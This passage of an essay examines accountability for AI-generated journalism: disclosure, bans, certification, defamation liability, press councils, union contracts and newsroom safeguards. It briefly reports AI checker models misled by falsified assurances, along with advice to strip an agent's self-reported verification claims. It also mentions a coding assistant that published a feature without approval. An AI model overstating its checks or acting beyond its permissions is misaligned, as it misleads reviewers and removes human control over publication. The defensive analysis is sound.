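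In *AI commentaries are an abomination*, Kennedy accepts the comparison with ghostwriting but uses it to criticise the "slipshod standards" of opinion pages in general. If readers should know that AI wrote a column, they should probably also know when a press officer wrote one. The comparison is a weak defence of not disclosing AI use, because ghostwriting may be just as misleading.

An argument is also hard to separate from its wording. Experiments described earlier found that assistants can shift writers' opinions, and that AI drafts make people seem more confident and more extreme than their own writing does. An author may sincerely endorse a finished column whose argument came partly from the model. Detectors may eventually help editors with this. Desai and colleagues had models judge separately who supplied a text's ideas and who wrote its prose, and Claude Fable 5.2 was right about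 the ideas 97 percent of the time. But only 50 of the 860 test documents combined AI ideas with human prose, all of them stories, and nobody has shown that the method works on a financier's column.

The investor Jason Calacanis objected on different grounds, calling it "unforgivable" to publish such a piece without disclosure in the first sentence. He argued that an opinion isn't worth publishing if its author can't be bothered to write it. He treats the effort of writing as evidence that the author has thought the matter through. It often is, but a busy expert who has thought hard about bonds for forty years may still write badly.

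### Editors who say no

Joshua Benton of the journalism site Nieman Lab contacted opinion editors at 24 American newspapers after Gigot's statement. *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that none of those who replied would accept AI-written pieces. The Los Angeles Times allows outside contributors to use AI for research but not to generate text. USA Today allows AI only for basic spelling and grammar checks. Chris Jones of the Chicago Tribune wants opinions "crafted and honed by humans".

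AI drafted Abu-Fadel's article too, and a note at the end says it was carefully edited. But the text quotes someone called Fleischer without explaining who that is, which careful editing should have caught.

Bans are hard to enforce. The Denver Post screens submissions with a detector, but its opinion editor is certain the paper has unknowingly published AI-written material. Semafor's count suggests the national papers have the same problem.

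| Newspaper | Rule for guest writers | Guest pieces Pangram flagged in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | The argument must be the author's own | 21 |
| New York Times | No AI in developing or drafting an essay | 12 |
| Washington Post | Writers must confirm that they did not create or alter the piece with AI | 17 |

The Journal's figure is the 50 flagged pieces minus those in the other two papers. Without the number of guest articles at each paper, the counts can't show whether bans reduce the use of AI, but they do suggest that bans fail to keep it out.

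A failed ban on AI writing can mislead readers more than a permissive policy does. When a newspaper says it publishes only human writing, readers can reasonably assume every unlabeled column is human-written. The Journal's readers, by contrast, know from the Druckenmiller affair that a column may be AI-written, though the paper won't tell them which ones are.

People who consider their writing their own can also break strict rules on AI. Pangram rated a Washington Post column by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, as 100 percent AI. Schnell told Semafor that the essay came from his own thinking and that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. He added that detectors can be biased against non-native English speakers like him. Earlier research found such a bias, and the newer tests on human texts don't settle whether it persists. Much of the dispute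 also depends on definitions, because the Post's rule, taken literally, excludes even the help Schnell described, which many writers would consider ordinary editing.

Helen Jung of the Oregonian finds it hard to justify banning ordinary contributors from polishing their writing with AI when communications staff write or heavily edit columns for executives and officials. She would still reject a piece whose argument or draft came from AI. Disclosure is a less drastic option. In August, the Financial Times, which also bans AI in writing, added a note to a guest column and acknowledged that AI had been used to shorten it, but only after readers questioned the piece. This told readers roughly what the AI had done.

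### Certificates for human work

Some publishers now label human writing instead. In November 2026, Press Gazette said it was believed to be the first news outlet independently verified as "human made". Its system, MadeByHumans, runs several AI detectors on articles and images before publication, alongside checks by editors. If the detectors find signs of AI, an editor must review the material before overriding the warning. Articles that pass can carry a badge linked to a certificate, as Abu-Fadel (2026) describes in *Press Gazette says it may be first verified 'human-made' news outlet*.

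Press Gazette has a commercial interest in the scheme. It and the paywall company Flip-Pay each own half of the venture behind MadeByHumans, and the venture sells the checks to other publishers. "Independently verified" therefore overstates the certificate's independence, because Press Gazette's own joint venture issued it. The announcement includes no accuracy figures and no mention of an outside audit. A rival scheme, Proudly Human (2026), had announced in April that Quibble was the first publisher it had certified for fully human-created content. Both claims could be true, since Press Gazette claims only to be the first news outlet.

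The scheme addresses a real problem. Press Gazette has identified more than 1,000 articles based on comments from experts invented by AI, and an editor would want a warning before publishing one. The badge's meaning for readers is less clear. In its launch announcement, Press Gazette promotes the system's use of Pangram 4, which separates human writing polished with AI from fully AI-generated text. This allows for journalists who use AI for transcripts, research or light editing, but a reader who sees "human made" may well assume that AI had no part in the article.

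Readers also learn little about accuracy from a badge, because people invent quotations too. Detectors can't tell whether AI proposed the topic or found the sources. MadeByHumans can issue a different badge when a publisher discloses that AI helped with an article, and it records which checks were run. Readers might learn more from that record than from either badge if it showed which facts an editor had confirmed as well as which detectors had run.

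## Who answers for a published mistake

Someone harmed by a mistake in an article needs a person or company to hold responsible, whatever label or badge the article carried. Suppose the newspaper prints its bus fare report with the invented quotation, and the passengers' group objects. The model can't apologise or pay damages. The group might blame the newspaper's owner, the editor who approved the text, the manager who set up the system or the company that supplied the model.

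Editorial responsibility is the ultimate legal responsibility for a publication. It doesn't depend on control over each text, so a company that publishes AI articles without reading them is responsible for all of them. Someone with little control and no ultimate responsibility can also be blamed. For example, a reviewer may lose her job over an error made by a system she didn't design, in a queue too long for her to read.

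### Two European definitions

In the EU, a publisher can leave reviewed AI text unlabelled only if somebody also holds editorial responsibility. The European Commission explains in paragraph 138 of its guidelines that this responsibility covers the review, and that an individual, an editorial board or the publishing company may hold it. The public should also be able to find the holder's identity and contact details easily. A website may put these in its terms and conditions, although the Commission does not accept an AI label that appears only there.

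These details can give a function, such as editor-in-chief, and need not identify the person who reviewed the text. The organisation that decides how to use the AI system has the duty to label. Under paragraph 14, journalists who use the system on their employer's instructions do not share that duty, and a publisher that hires freelancers keeps it. If a reviewer only skims a draft, her employer can lose the exemption and would pay the fine, though it could still discipline her.

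The European Media Freedom Act's definition depends on effective control over the selection and organisation of what a service publishes, whether or not national law makes the holder liable. The AI Act's condition concerns who would answer in court. At most newspapers, the same company controls what is published and is legally answerable for it. At Redazione Zero, the publisher accepts the consequences of decisions that he leaves to software, which probably satisfies the AI Act's condition, but it is debatable whether writing the rules gives him effective control over selection. The Commission keeps the two concepts distinct because the AI Act also applies to organisations outside the media.

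### Defamation by accident

Under English libel law, a publisher can be liable for a false story even if it did not mean to refer to a real person. *Artemus Jones in the 21st Century* (Cochrane, 2026) describes the case of a barrister called Artemus Jones, who sued the publishers of the Sunday Chronicle over a scandalous story about a man of that name at a festival in Dieppe. The publishers said they had made up both the name and the story, but in 1910 the House of Lords held that their intention did not matter. The same problem arises when a model generates a false scandal about someone with a common name, and proving that nobody meant any harm does little to help the publisher.

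In an example from *Defamation in the AI Age*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, a reporter asks an AI tool about a college football player and prints its answer unchecked. The answer includes an arrest and a cheating allegation that belong to another player with the same name. The misidentified player sues the reporter, the newspaper and the AI company.

American law makes such claims harder to win because it requires fault. A private person must usually show at least negligence, and a public figure must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A publisher may still be liable for a mistake made in good faith. In August 2026, in a case that did not involve AI, a federal jury in Alabama found the New York Times liable for inaccurate reporting. The college basketball player who sued said the reporting had linked him with a murder. Fortune (2026)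 reported that the newspaper called it "an honest mistake".

Where fault matters, a record of the review can be used as evidence. A note that the editor phoned the passengers' group would help the newspaper show that it took care, but a log showing approval after four seconds would help the group. The American rule for public figures fits AI text less well because it depends on what somebody at the publisher believed. A publisher that ran an unread draft about a politician could argue that nobody there had doubted it, but a court might well find that running unread text from a tool known to invent quotations is reckless in itself.

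Early court rulings on AI output suggest that whoever publishes it tends to be liable. A Beijing court ordered a public apology from a person who had spread an AI-generated video about a livestreaming company, rejecting the defence that AI had created it, according to MLex's *Beijing court rejects AI defense in defamation case* (2026). In Munich, a court treated the AI summaries above Google's search results as Google's own content. The summaries had wrongly linked two publishers to scams, UTS (2026) reports. According to ASIS International, the court reasoned that only Google could correct the system and that a warning to check the answers was insufficient. The June 2026 ruling is preliminary, and Google said it would appeal.

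The third case had the opposite result. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes how a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in 2025. Riehl had not believed the accusation and never published it, but if he had published it, Walters would have had a much more obvious defendant than OpenAI.

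None of these three cases involved an editor who had read and approved an AI draft, so they don't show how much credit a court would give for a careful review that missed a mistake.

### What press councils have decided

Press councils judge complaints against publications under a code of conduct, and they have mostly treated AI as one more tool. The British regulator IPSO holds that responsibility "always rests with the publisher", as its standards officer puts it (Steigenberger, *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*). South Africa's press council took the same position in January 2024 and added that people must check any AI-generated material (Ndlovu, 2024, *Publications are responsible for AI errors*). The German council amended its code to make publications ethically responsible for all editorial content, however they produce it, but declined to require labels on AI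 text (Deutscher Presserat, *Redaktionen auch für KI-generierte Inhalte ethisch verantwortlich*).

In March 2026 the German Press Council reprimanded Business Insider's German site for publishing an AI-written first-person account of working from home with a small child under a woman's name. The site later deleted the text, but the council still found serious breaches of the duties to be truthful, take care and correct errors (Deutscher Presserat's *Rügen für Sylt-Video, KI-Bericht und Schleichwerbung* (2026)).

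Two other reprimands from the same month suggest how the council would respond to an editor who blamed the model, although AI played no stated part in either. The Berliner Zeitung had relied on another outlet's report that a group of Afghans missed a connecting flight because they were shopping, when one of them had needed a wheelchair that wasn't there. The council still found that the paper had failed in its duty of care. The magazine TV Digital argued that it was not responsible for health pages that came from another of its publisher's products, but the council held its editors responsible for everything in the magazine.

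Companies that write their own advertising get similar treatment. The Irish retailer Molloy's told the advertising watchdog that an AI tool had written its advertisement for Buckfast, a fortified wine. The complaint was that the text implied alcohol could improve a person's abilities. Molloy's apologised and replaced the text, but the watchdog upheld the complaint, according to The Irish Times' *Watchdog upholds complaint against ‘tongue-in-cheek’ Buckfast advert written by AI* (2025).

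### The moral crumple zone

These decisions settle who answers to the public, but a publisher still decides whom to blame internally. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents involving automated systems and found that people may assign responsibility to a human who had only limited control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France flight and the safety driver in a self-driving Uber, according to Memex's *Moral crumple zones*.

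Long before automation, some newspapers in nineteenth-century Germany employed a *Sitzredakteur*, a nominal editor whose main job was to serve the prison sentences for what colleagues had written.

An overloaded reviewer can end up in a similar position without anyone intending it. Suppose that she receives N drafts a day and has time to check m of them properly, that a share q of drafts contain a serious error, and that she catches a share d of the errors in the drafts she checks. If she approves the rest unread, the number of errors published each day is

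q(N − m) + qm(1 − d)

Suppose a reviewer has to approve 120 drafts in an eight-hour day, and a proper check takes 20 minutes. She can check 24, so the other 96 go through unread. If 5 percent of drafts contain a serious error and she catches 70 percent of those in the drafts she checks, 4.8 errors a day are published because of the workload and 0.36 because she missed them. Her own mistakes account for about 7 percent of the total. Replacing her with a flawless reviewer would prevent 0.36 errors a day, while hiring a second reviewer no better than she is would prevent 0.84. These numbers are invented, but a publisher that fires the reviewer in such a case leaves most of the problem in place.

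The editor isn't blameless, because she approved 96 drafts without checking them. A pilot has to act at once when an aircraft is failing, but an editor can leave a draft in the queue, usually with no worse result than a late story. If she was free to do that, she shares the blame for approving the drafts, but if her employer would have punished the delay, Elish's description fits her well.

The New York Times bureau chief who printed an AI summary as a quotation had used the tool in his own reporting and could have looked up the speech, so blaming him is reasonable. Reporters at the newspaper chain McClatchy have less control. The company supplies the tool that repackages their stories and intends to put their names on the results unless a union contract forbids it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026). Reporters at its Idaho Statesman feared that refusing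 would leave them behind in page views, which managers track. Reporters at the Sacramento Bee do withhold their names, but the byline then reads "Edited by" and an editor's name, which makes the editor the person closest to any mistake.

### Does a name make people look?

Even so, there is a good case for naming someone. A person who must answer for a mistake has a reason to look for it and to refuse a draft she can't check. Lijo's model of review supports this, because a reviewer who considers only her own lost time may not check at all. Making her answerable means she also bears some of the wider consequences of a mistake.

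But accountability can only make her use the time she has. In the experiment with emissions figures, a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference to performance, perhaps because the participants were already trying. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) points out that pilots are legally responsible for an aircraft even while software flies it. Aviation rules also limit pilots' working hours, but no equivalent law limits the number of drafts a newspaper editor reviews. A frightened reviewer may also hide mistakes instead of reporting them, or reject anything controversial, including true stories.

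The argument for holding someone responsible is strongest for the publisher, which can respond to a lawsuit by hiring another reviewer or publishing less. A named editor with real authority over the queue can do the same. If a named reviewer lacks that authority, naming them mostly settles in advance who will be blamed.

### The Politico arbitration

Journalists at Politico tried to hold the company accountable for launching AI products that nobody reviewed. Their first union contract, ratified in 2024, required 60 days' notice and bargaining before the company introduced AI tools that would materially affect their duties or could lead to layoffs. It also required any AI used in newsgathering to meet the company's ethical standards and have human oversight. The union filed its first grievances in August 2024 and later took disputes over two products to arbitration.

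One was Live Summaries, which covered the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate that year. The other, Report-Builder, produced 500-word policy reports for subscribers that cited journalists' articles. On 26 November 2025 the arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that Politico had run the summaries prominently on its homepage without human editing and left their errors uncorrected. It had also released the reports without editorial review despite "glaring errors". He wrote that if accuracy and accountability are the baseline, AI "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

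He limited that comparison to AI "as used in these instances". It concerned unedited output from 2024, so it is weak evidence about a draft by a current model that a competent editor has checked. He was also interpreting one company's contract, so other publishers don't have to follow the ruling. The detailed findings come from the union that won, but Politico's leaders did not dispute them in their statement to staff, which Ponsford (2025) reproduces in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*. They said they respected the decision but "must adapt quickly".

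The remedy came in 2026, when Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries (NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*). Washington Post staff who objected to error-filled AI podcasts could only complain, but Politico's staff could use their contract to force a ruling, although it took more than a year.

### What other contracts cover

Union contracts since then have addressed different parts of the problem. Staff at CBS News 24/7, a streaming service, won notice of new generative AI systems and the right to keep their names off AI-produced work, according to TheWrap's *CBS News 24/7 Union Ratifies Contract With AI Guardrails*. Withholding a byline protects a journalist's reputation but doesn't make the text more accurate. A contract won by the Washington and Idaho NewsGuilds, whose members include McClatchy staff, forbids using AI for members'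 work without direct oversight by union journalists. It also bans mandatory production quotas in performance reviews, The Stand reports. The quota ban may do more for accuracy, because it weakens one reason to approve a draft too quickly.

In April 2026 the chief product officer of ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, said it was too soon to make explicit guarantees about AI in a multiyear contract. The contract its staff later ratified requires an AI policy that includes human involvement in implementing AI tools, along with a committee on which union members have a say (NewsGuild's *ProPublica Guild wins first contract on third anniversary of its union recognition*). Human involvement in introducing a tool is a weaker promise than human review of each text. The contract also guarantees due process in disciplinary cases, so a reviewer blamed for a system's failure could make the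 employer justify the blame.

Other publishers have promised less in writing. The New York Times forbids its newsroom to use generative AI without human guidance and review, but managers were reluctant to put that rule in a contract, arguing that changing technology requires flexibility. The Seattle Times has agreed that AI won't interview sources or write stories. Its union says copy editors remain unprotected, according to *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI, calling for job protections* (Kaste, 2026). Copy editors are among the people most likely to catch an AI tool's mistakes. Contracts also exclude most journalists, since only about one in six of those employed at American news outlets belonged to a union in 2022, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *In a Volatile Landscape for AI and Labor Rights*.

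### Prompts, targets and time

A review of 209 academic and other sources by Sorrentino and colleagues suggests why newsrooms may be blamed for decisions they don't fully control. They divide editorial authority into the right to decide what to publish, recognition as a legitimate source of knowledge, and responsibility for the result. They argue that journalists gradually defer to language models, without any policy to do so, because the models imitate the institution's voice and fit easily into daily work. Decisions also move from the newsroom to the companies that supply AI systems and distribute news, but responsibility is harder to transfer because nobody can hold a model to account. The review is an interpretation of the literature, and Sorrentino and colleagues accept that another team might organise it differently. It describes how authority could shift but doesn't measure how far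 it has shifted.

Software agreements usually rule out holding the AI company responsible for mistakes or defamation, according to *How newsrooms are applying AI rules*, Media Helping Media's AI-assisted summary of a Reuters Institute report. The Munich court's reasoning somewhat supports leaving responsibility with the publisher, because a newspaper, unlike the subject of a false search summary, can correct or withhold the text. This arrangement is less fair when a supplier changes a model without telling its customers.

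If everyone who shaped a text is responsible for it, each of them can blame the others. The passengers' group shouldn't have to work out who wrote the prompt before it can get a correction. It makes sense for the publisher to answer for the mistake to everyone outside the organization, then trace it internally to whoever could most easily have prevented it.

| How the false quotation got into print | Who could most easily have prevented it |
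|---|---|
| The prompt demanded a quotation, but the source material had none | Whoever wrote the prompt |
| The reviewer had four minutes per article | Whoever set the target |
| The reviewer had time to ring the group but didn't | The reviewer |
| The company launched the tool with no review | The executives who approved the launch |
| The supplier changed the model without notice | The supplier, or the publisher if it could have tested the new version |

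The reviewer is mainly at fault in only one of these five cases, though her name is on the approval in most of them. Managers should also answer for the targets they set. Every newsroom works with limited time and somebody has to set targets, so the test should be whether a target was reasonable, just as a court would judge whether an editor took reasonable care.

McClatchy laid off ten of the Idaho Statesman's 18 reporters and three of its four editors in September 2026, according to *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). The paper had one editor for every four or five reporters before the cuts. The remaining editor has eight, as well as any AI versions of their stories. If that editor misses a mistake in an AI version, McClatchy's staffing decision will be part of the cause.

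## Design choices that keep the decision with a person

A publisher can prevent some mistakes by changing a reviewer's software and workload instead of telling her to be more careful. For example, an imaginary company sells payroll software and runs a blog for its customers, most of them small employers. An AI agent proposes topics and writes ten drafts a week. One editor, who has six hours a week for the blog, decides what to publish. Usually seven drafts are product tips and customer stories, and three involve tax or employment law, where a mistake could get a customer fined.

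This week, one of the three looks like an ordinary product tip. It explains how to prepare year-end reports and gives employers a filing deadline of 31 March. The tax authority has moved the deadline to 28 February, but the agent used last year's guidance.

### From written rules to rules in software

Many publishers have tried to control AI with written guidelines, which are easy to ignore. *Newsroom AI guidelines lack teeth, study finds* describes a University of Oxford comparison of guidelines from dozens of newsrooms in 12 countries. Few of these newsrooms had plans to enforce their guidelines. CNTI (2026), a research centre on news and technology, adds that newsroom policies rarely cover buying AI tools, although a tool's algorithms may subtly influence editorial decisions.

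In 2026 Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics from 13 countries for the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*. Some newsrooms had no formal rules, often because nobody had time to write them. Others had guidelines, committees and a person who approved AI output. A few larger organisations, including the BBC and the Finnish and Czech public broadcasters, had staff to oversee AI.

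Almost all of them saw human oversight as the main safeguard, but it was under strain. Annika Ruoranen, who led responsible AI at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, said she had to ask middle managers already busy with the daily news to take on AI governance as well. Sharma concludes that publishers should design systems that don't rely on people catching every error.

Few of the interviewees described such a system in use, so the interviews are better evidence of what managers want than of what works. Sharma also cites a survey of 448 newsrooms in which the most common measure of AI's success was efficiency, with 42 percent reporting time saved. Most safeguards look like a loss by that measure, because they take time and the measure doesn't count the mistakes they prevent.

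Tav Klitgaard, who runs the Danish outlet Zetland, prefers principles to rules because rules quickly go out of date. In CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026), he says of his own company's policy, "I doubt anyone ever looks at it." His objection applies to rules about particular models or prompts, but a rule about who can publish will still make sense after the company changes its model.

The table lists ten design choices. None of the evidence for them comes from a trial that introduced the design in some newsrooms and not in others.

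| Design choice | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI can save drafts but not publish them | Posts that nobody approved | In use, effect not measured |
| Reviewer decides what matters first | Adopting the AI's topics and mistakes | Borrowed from research on AI-assisted decisions |
| Stricter gates for riskier subjects | Too little care where mistakes do most harm | In use, effect not measured |
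| Sources beside each claim | Skipping checks because they are slow | In use; borrowed from research on AI-assisted decisions |
| Checker model before the person | Too many errors reaching the reviewer | In use; experiments on computer code |
| No AI changes after sign-off | Errors in text nobody reviewed | Problem measured in news articles, remedy untested |
| Logs of proposals, changes and refusals | Mistakes that nobody can trace | In use, effect not measured |
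| Regular review of prompts and sources | Proposal bias and outdated material | In use, effect not measured |
| Planted errors and sampling | Not knowing how many errors get through | Borrowed from experiments on reviewers |
| Limit on drafts per reviewer | Approving drafts unread | In use, effect not measured |

### Permission to save but not to publish

For less than six months, WordPress.com, a hosting service for blogs and other websites, let AI agents only read a customer's site. On 20 March 2026 it began to let them write as well. Agents gained 19 operations across posts, pages, comments, categories, tags and media, and a person has to approve every step, according to The Next Web (2026). Nicastro reports in *WordPress.com Enables AI Agents to Write & Manage Content* that the operations stay within each user's existing permissions. New content starts as a draft, and the service logs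 every action, according to ContentGrip's *WordPress lets AI agents take the wheel on content creation*.

Withholding an AI agent's permission to publish protects the blog better than requiring an editor's approval. An editor can approve a publishing prompt without reading the post, and after fifty harmless prompts she may well do so out of habit. An agent that lacks permission to publish never shows her that prompt.

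WordPress has a "contributor" role for users who may write posts but not publish them, so the payroll company should give the agent its own account with that role. If the agent used the editor's account, it could publish posts, and the only safeguard would be its prompt. The founder of Tucson Daily Brief had a similar problem when his coding assistant published a feature without his specific approval.

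Settings can also fail. One plugin that connects AI agents to WordPress sites had a bug that published a post when the user had asked for a draft. The company should test its own restriction by telling the agent to publish one dummy post and schedule another, then confirming that both attempts fail.

The restriction adds about a minute of work per post for the editor. Nothing new appears while she is on holiday, which hardly matters for a payroll blog but would matter for a site that issues storm warnings. The restriction also doesn't correct the wrong deadline in the draft, because it requires a person to publish the post but doesn't require her to check it.

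### Deciding before reading the AI's proposal

Before opening the agent's list of topics, the editor could spend 15 minutes writing her own, using information the agent doesn't have, such as the week's calls to customer support. If she opens the agent's list first, she will probably spend her time choosing among its topics. With her own list, she will notice if forty customers asked about a new sick-pay rule and the agent hasn't proposed a post on it. This design can repair an omission, which few others can, because it gives the editor knowledge from outside the system.

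The same method works for a single draft. Before opening the draft on year-end reports, the editor notes what readers need to know (who must file, by when, and the penalty for filing late) and looks up the deadline. When she then reads "31 March", she knows it is wrong. If she had read the draft first, her research might only have confirmed the mistake, as it did for participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment.

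*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), a study of AI models that check computer code, cites research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. Sharma describes a working paper by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave that shows why a step like this is needed. Across three studies with 1,372 participants, people adopted AI answers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, and their confidence rose anyway. But neither piece of research was about editors choosing topics, where there may be no single right answer.

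Deciding first can also entrench the editor's own habits. David Caswell, who worked at the BBC during Britain's EU referendum, told Sharma that its newsroom missed the anger behind the Brexit vote because its staff all lived in or around London. The agent's list might help an editor with a similar blind spot, so she should still read it after writing her own.

### Stricter gates for tax and law

The Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, sets different rules for different tasks. Under its 2023 standards, AP staff did not use ChatGPT to create publishable content and had to treat any generative AI output as "unvetted source material". AP's *Updates to generative AI standards* later allowed experiments with Spanish translations, story summaries and headlines. Each experiment started from an AP journalist's work, and a journalist edited the result.

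AP revised its AI rules again in 2026. Journalists may now use AI for early research, translation, transcription, summaries of documents and stories, headlines, grammar and search optimisation, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026). AI may not replace original reporting, source verification, fact-checking or editorial judgement, and a journalist must review all AI output.

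These rules don't distinguish between subjects, but a headline about a court case can do more damage than one about a local competition. Some outlets vary their rules by subject. Redazione Zero bans crime and court reporting and medical advice, while Tucson Daily Brief reserves human review for higher-stakes reports. The payroll blog could let AI suggest headlines for any subject but require both a payroll specialist and the editor to approve drafts that involve tax or employment law.

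A second reviewer who knows the rules matters because extra time won't help an editor who doesn't. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment missed most errors that took an understanding of the rules to spot. If the second reviewer spends 20 minutes on each of the three weekly drafts, the company pays for an extra hour of work a week.

The editor's own time also needs dividing. In Lijo's model of review as a search, the chance that a reviewer misses a fault after t minutes is

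e^(−t/κ)

where κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find a fault. Suppose that κ is 15, that all ten drafts are equally likely to contain a fault, and that a published fault in a tax or law post does ten times as much harm as one in a routine post. If the editor splits her six hours equally, each draft gets 36 minutes and she misses about 9 percent of faults in both groups.

Total harm is lowest when an extra minute would prevent the same amount of harm on either kind of draft. In the model, this happens when she spends κ × ln(10), or about 35 minutes, longer on each risky draft than on each routine one. She then spends about 60 minutes on each of the three risky drafts and 26 on each of the seven routine ones, and misses about 2 percent of faults in the risky drafts and 18 percent in the others. Total harm falls by 46 percent, but the number of published faults rises by about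 the same proportion, so a company that judged her by the number of corrections would wrongly conclude that her work had got worse.

Sorting by topic would send the draft on year-end reports to the easier gate, because it looks like a product tip. It is safer to send any draft containing a deadline, a tax rate or a legal duty to the stricter gate, whatever its topic. A simple program can search for dates and percentages. It will also stop some harmless drafts, such as a customer story that mentions an anniversary, but the editor can release these after a glance.

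### The source beside the sentence

Checking a claim takes much longer if the editor has to find its source first. The software could instead show each sentence beside the passage the AI relied on for it. At Scroll, an Indian news site, Sannuta Raghu has been introducing a framework called News Atom, which labels the parts of a story at sentence level with their origin, attribution and editorial context. She and the IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, are exploring whether the framework could become a common data standard.

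The format of the source affects whether people use it. Liu and Gao report earlier findings that explanations can increase people's reliance on an AI's advice, but that they reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. If the tool displays the relevant sentence of a forty-page guide with the guide's publication date, an editor can check it in seconds, whereas a link to the whole guide leaves the editor to search for it.

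An editor may still not look at the cited passage. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is responsible for AI at Czech Television, told the Reuters Institute, "It is very easy not to open the citation snippets." Displaying the passage automatically would remove the need to open it, but not the temptation to treat the presence of a source as proof.

The draft on year-end reports gives the date as 31 March, and its source agrees. The editor would find the problem only by checking the date of the guidance or a second source. She can use her earlier notes to identify which claims to verify independently, and skim the sources for the rest.

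For a small blog, the main expense is the software. Some sentences also have no single source, such as the claim that most small employers find payroll stressful. The editor could require the AI to mark such sentences as unsupported, and could then cut them or find evidence.

### A checker model that reports only doubts

A checker model like VG's can save an editor time by removing errors first, but it can't yet replace her. The American news site Axios has a tool called Axiomizer that helps reporters tidy their copy, and Axios staff keep testing whether it can also check facts. Eileen O'Reilly, the site's head of standards, told CJR that it misses some errors and sometimes flags correct statements as wrong, although it is getting closer.

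Liu and Gao's experiments help explain how a checker can fail. They took pairs of software functions, one with a security flaw and the other with the flaw fixed, and asked AI models to judge whether each was safe. Some models also received notes from an analyser, a program that inspects code by fixed rules. The researchers had falsified some of these notes to indicate either that a missing safety check was present (a false assurance) or that an existing one was missing (a false alarm). The study used 916 pairs, 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

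The models tended to accept false assurances without investigating, which lowered their detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it.

If the writing agent ends its draft with a note that it has verified all dates, the payroll company should delete the note before passing the draft to the checker model. The company could instead instruct the checker to distrust such notes, but that would be less reliable. In Liu and Gao's tests, instructions didn't consistently reduce misplaced trust, and the best one failed when they repeated the test on new data.

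One model's accuracy with false assurances present rose by 12 points on 300 new pairs when it checked each of the analyser's claims in a separate step and then saw which had failed. A second model's gain was half as large and could have been chance. On the blog, the checker would compare one sentence at a time with the tax authority's current website instead of the guidance the agent used.

A long checklist may not help. In a preliminary test on 30 pairs of functions, a model judged both versions correctly in ten pairs without the analyser's notes. When the notes were written as a checklist, it got only five or six pairs right, because it called more functions safe after working through the items. The test was small, but people who fill in checklists may have the same problem.

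Code is easier to check than prose because the model usually has the evidence available. The findings are also about how models treat other tools, so they only suggest how an editor would treat a checker's results. But automation bias can affect editors too, and an editor may skim any sentence the checker hasn't marked in red, especially if it marks sound sentences in green.

The company can reduce this conflict between the checker and the editor's attention by never showing green marks and by hiding the red ones until she has finished her own reading. She then compares her list of problems with the checker's. This loses some of the time the checker saves, so it makes most sense for the three risky drafts. For product tips, the company could let the checker send faulty drafts back to the agent before she sees them. That too can make her complacent, since a reviewer who rarely finds errors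 may stop looking.

### After the editor approves

Approval means little if software can change the text afterwards, as Yu and colleagues' tests of AI adaptations showed. The EU's exception for reviewed text doesn't cover substantive AI changes after sign-off. The blog's software can prevent such changes by storing the approved version and publishing only that version. If the agent later rewrites a headline, the post goes back into the queue with the change highlighted.

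The editor's workload depends on how many versions of each post the company wants. If the agent turns each of ten posts into a newsletter item and a social media post, the editor has 30 texts to approve instead of ten. She might write two-sentence summaries faster than she could check the agent's.

A lock can also delay an urgent correction. Suppose a customer reports on a Saturday that a post gives the wrong deadline, and the editor isn't working. The company should let any member of staff take a post down but require the editor's approval to put it back. Reuters follows a similar principle for AI tools. Jane Barrett, its head of product, told CJR that its governance committee always keeps a "kill switch" for them.

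When a mistake gets through, the editor can use a log to trace where it came from. For the post on year-end reports, the log would need to contain the prompt, the model version, the sources retrieved, the agent's draft, the checker's warnings and the editor's changes. It should also list the topics and drafts the editor refused, with her reasons. If she has rejected three drafts for using old guidance, the fault is probably in the source settings, and correcting them saves her from having to catch the same mistake again.

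WordPress.com's log records what an agent did on the site. A log of that kind probably won't reveal proposal bias, because considering and dropping a topic is not an action on the site. The company also needs to save the agent's longer list of candidate topics.

Logs take little time to keep, but they can be unfair to the editor. They record to the second when she clicked to approve a post, but rarely that her manager asked for ten posts by Friday. If the company also logs targets and deadlines, it can more easily see when the workload caused a mistake. Logs may also contain customers' names or confidential details, so the company has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

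### Reviewing prompts and sources

An approved prompt can go wrong without anyone changing it. The payroll agent's instruction to "use official guidance" was sound until the guidance changed and the old version stayed in its document store. Someone has to review prompts and stored documents regularly, because an editor who reads one draft at a time sees only their effects.

Publishers review their AI tools, policies and source blacklists at different intervals. A committee chaired by Reuters' editor-in-chief meets monthly to examine the AI tools that staff use or build. It tests them against the agency's standards and gives feedback before approving them. The Wall Street Journal aims to review its AI policy every six months, or after a big change in technology. The German news agency dpa and a group of photo agencies continuously revise a blacklist of suspicious picture sources.

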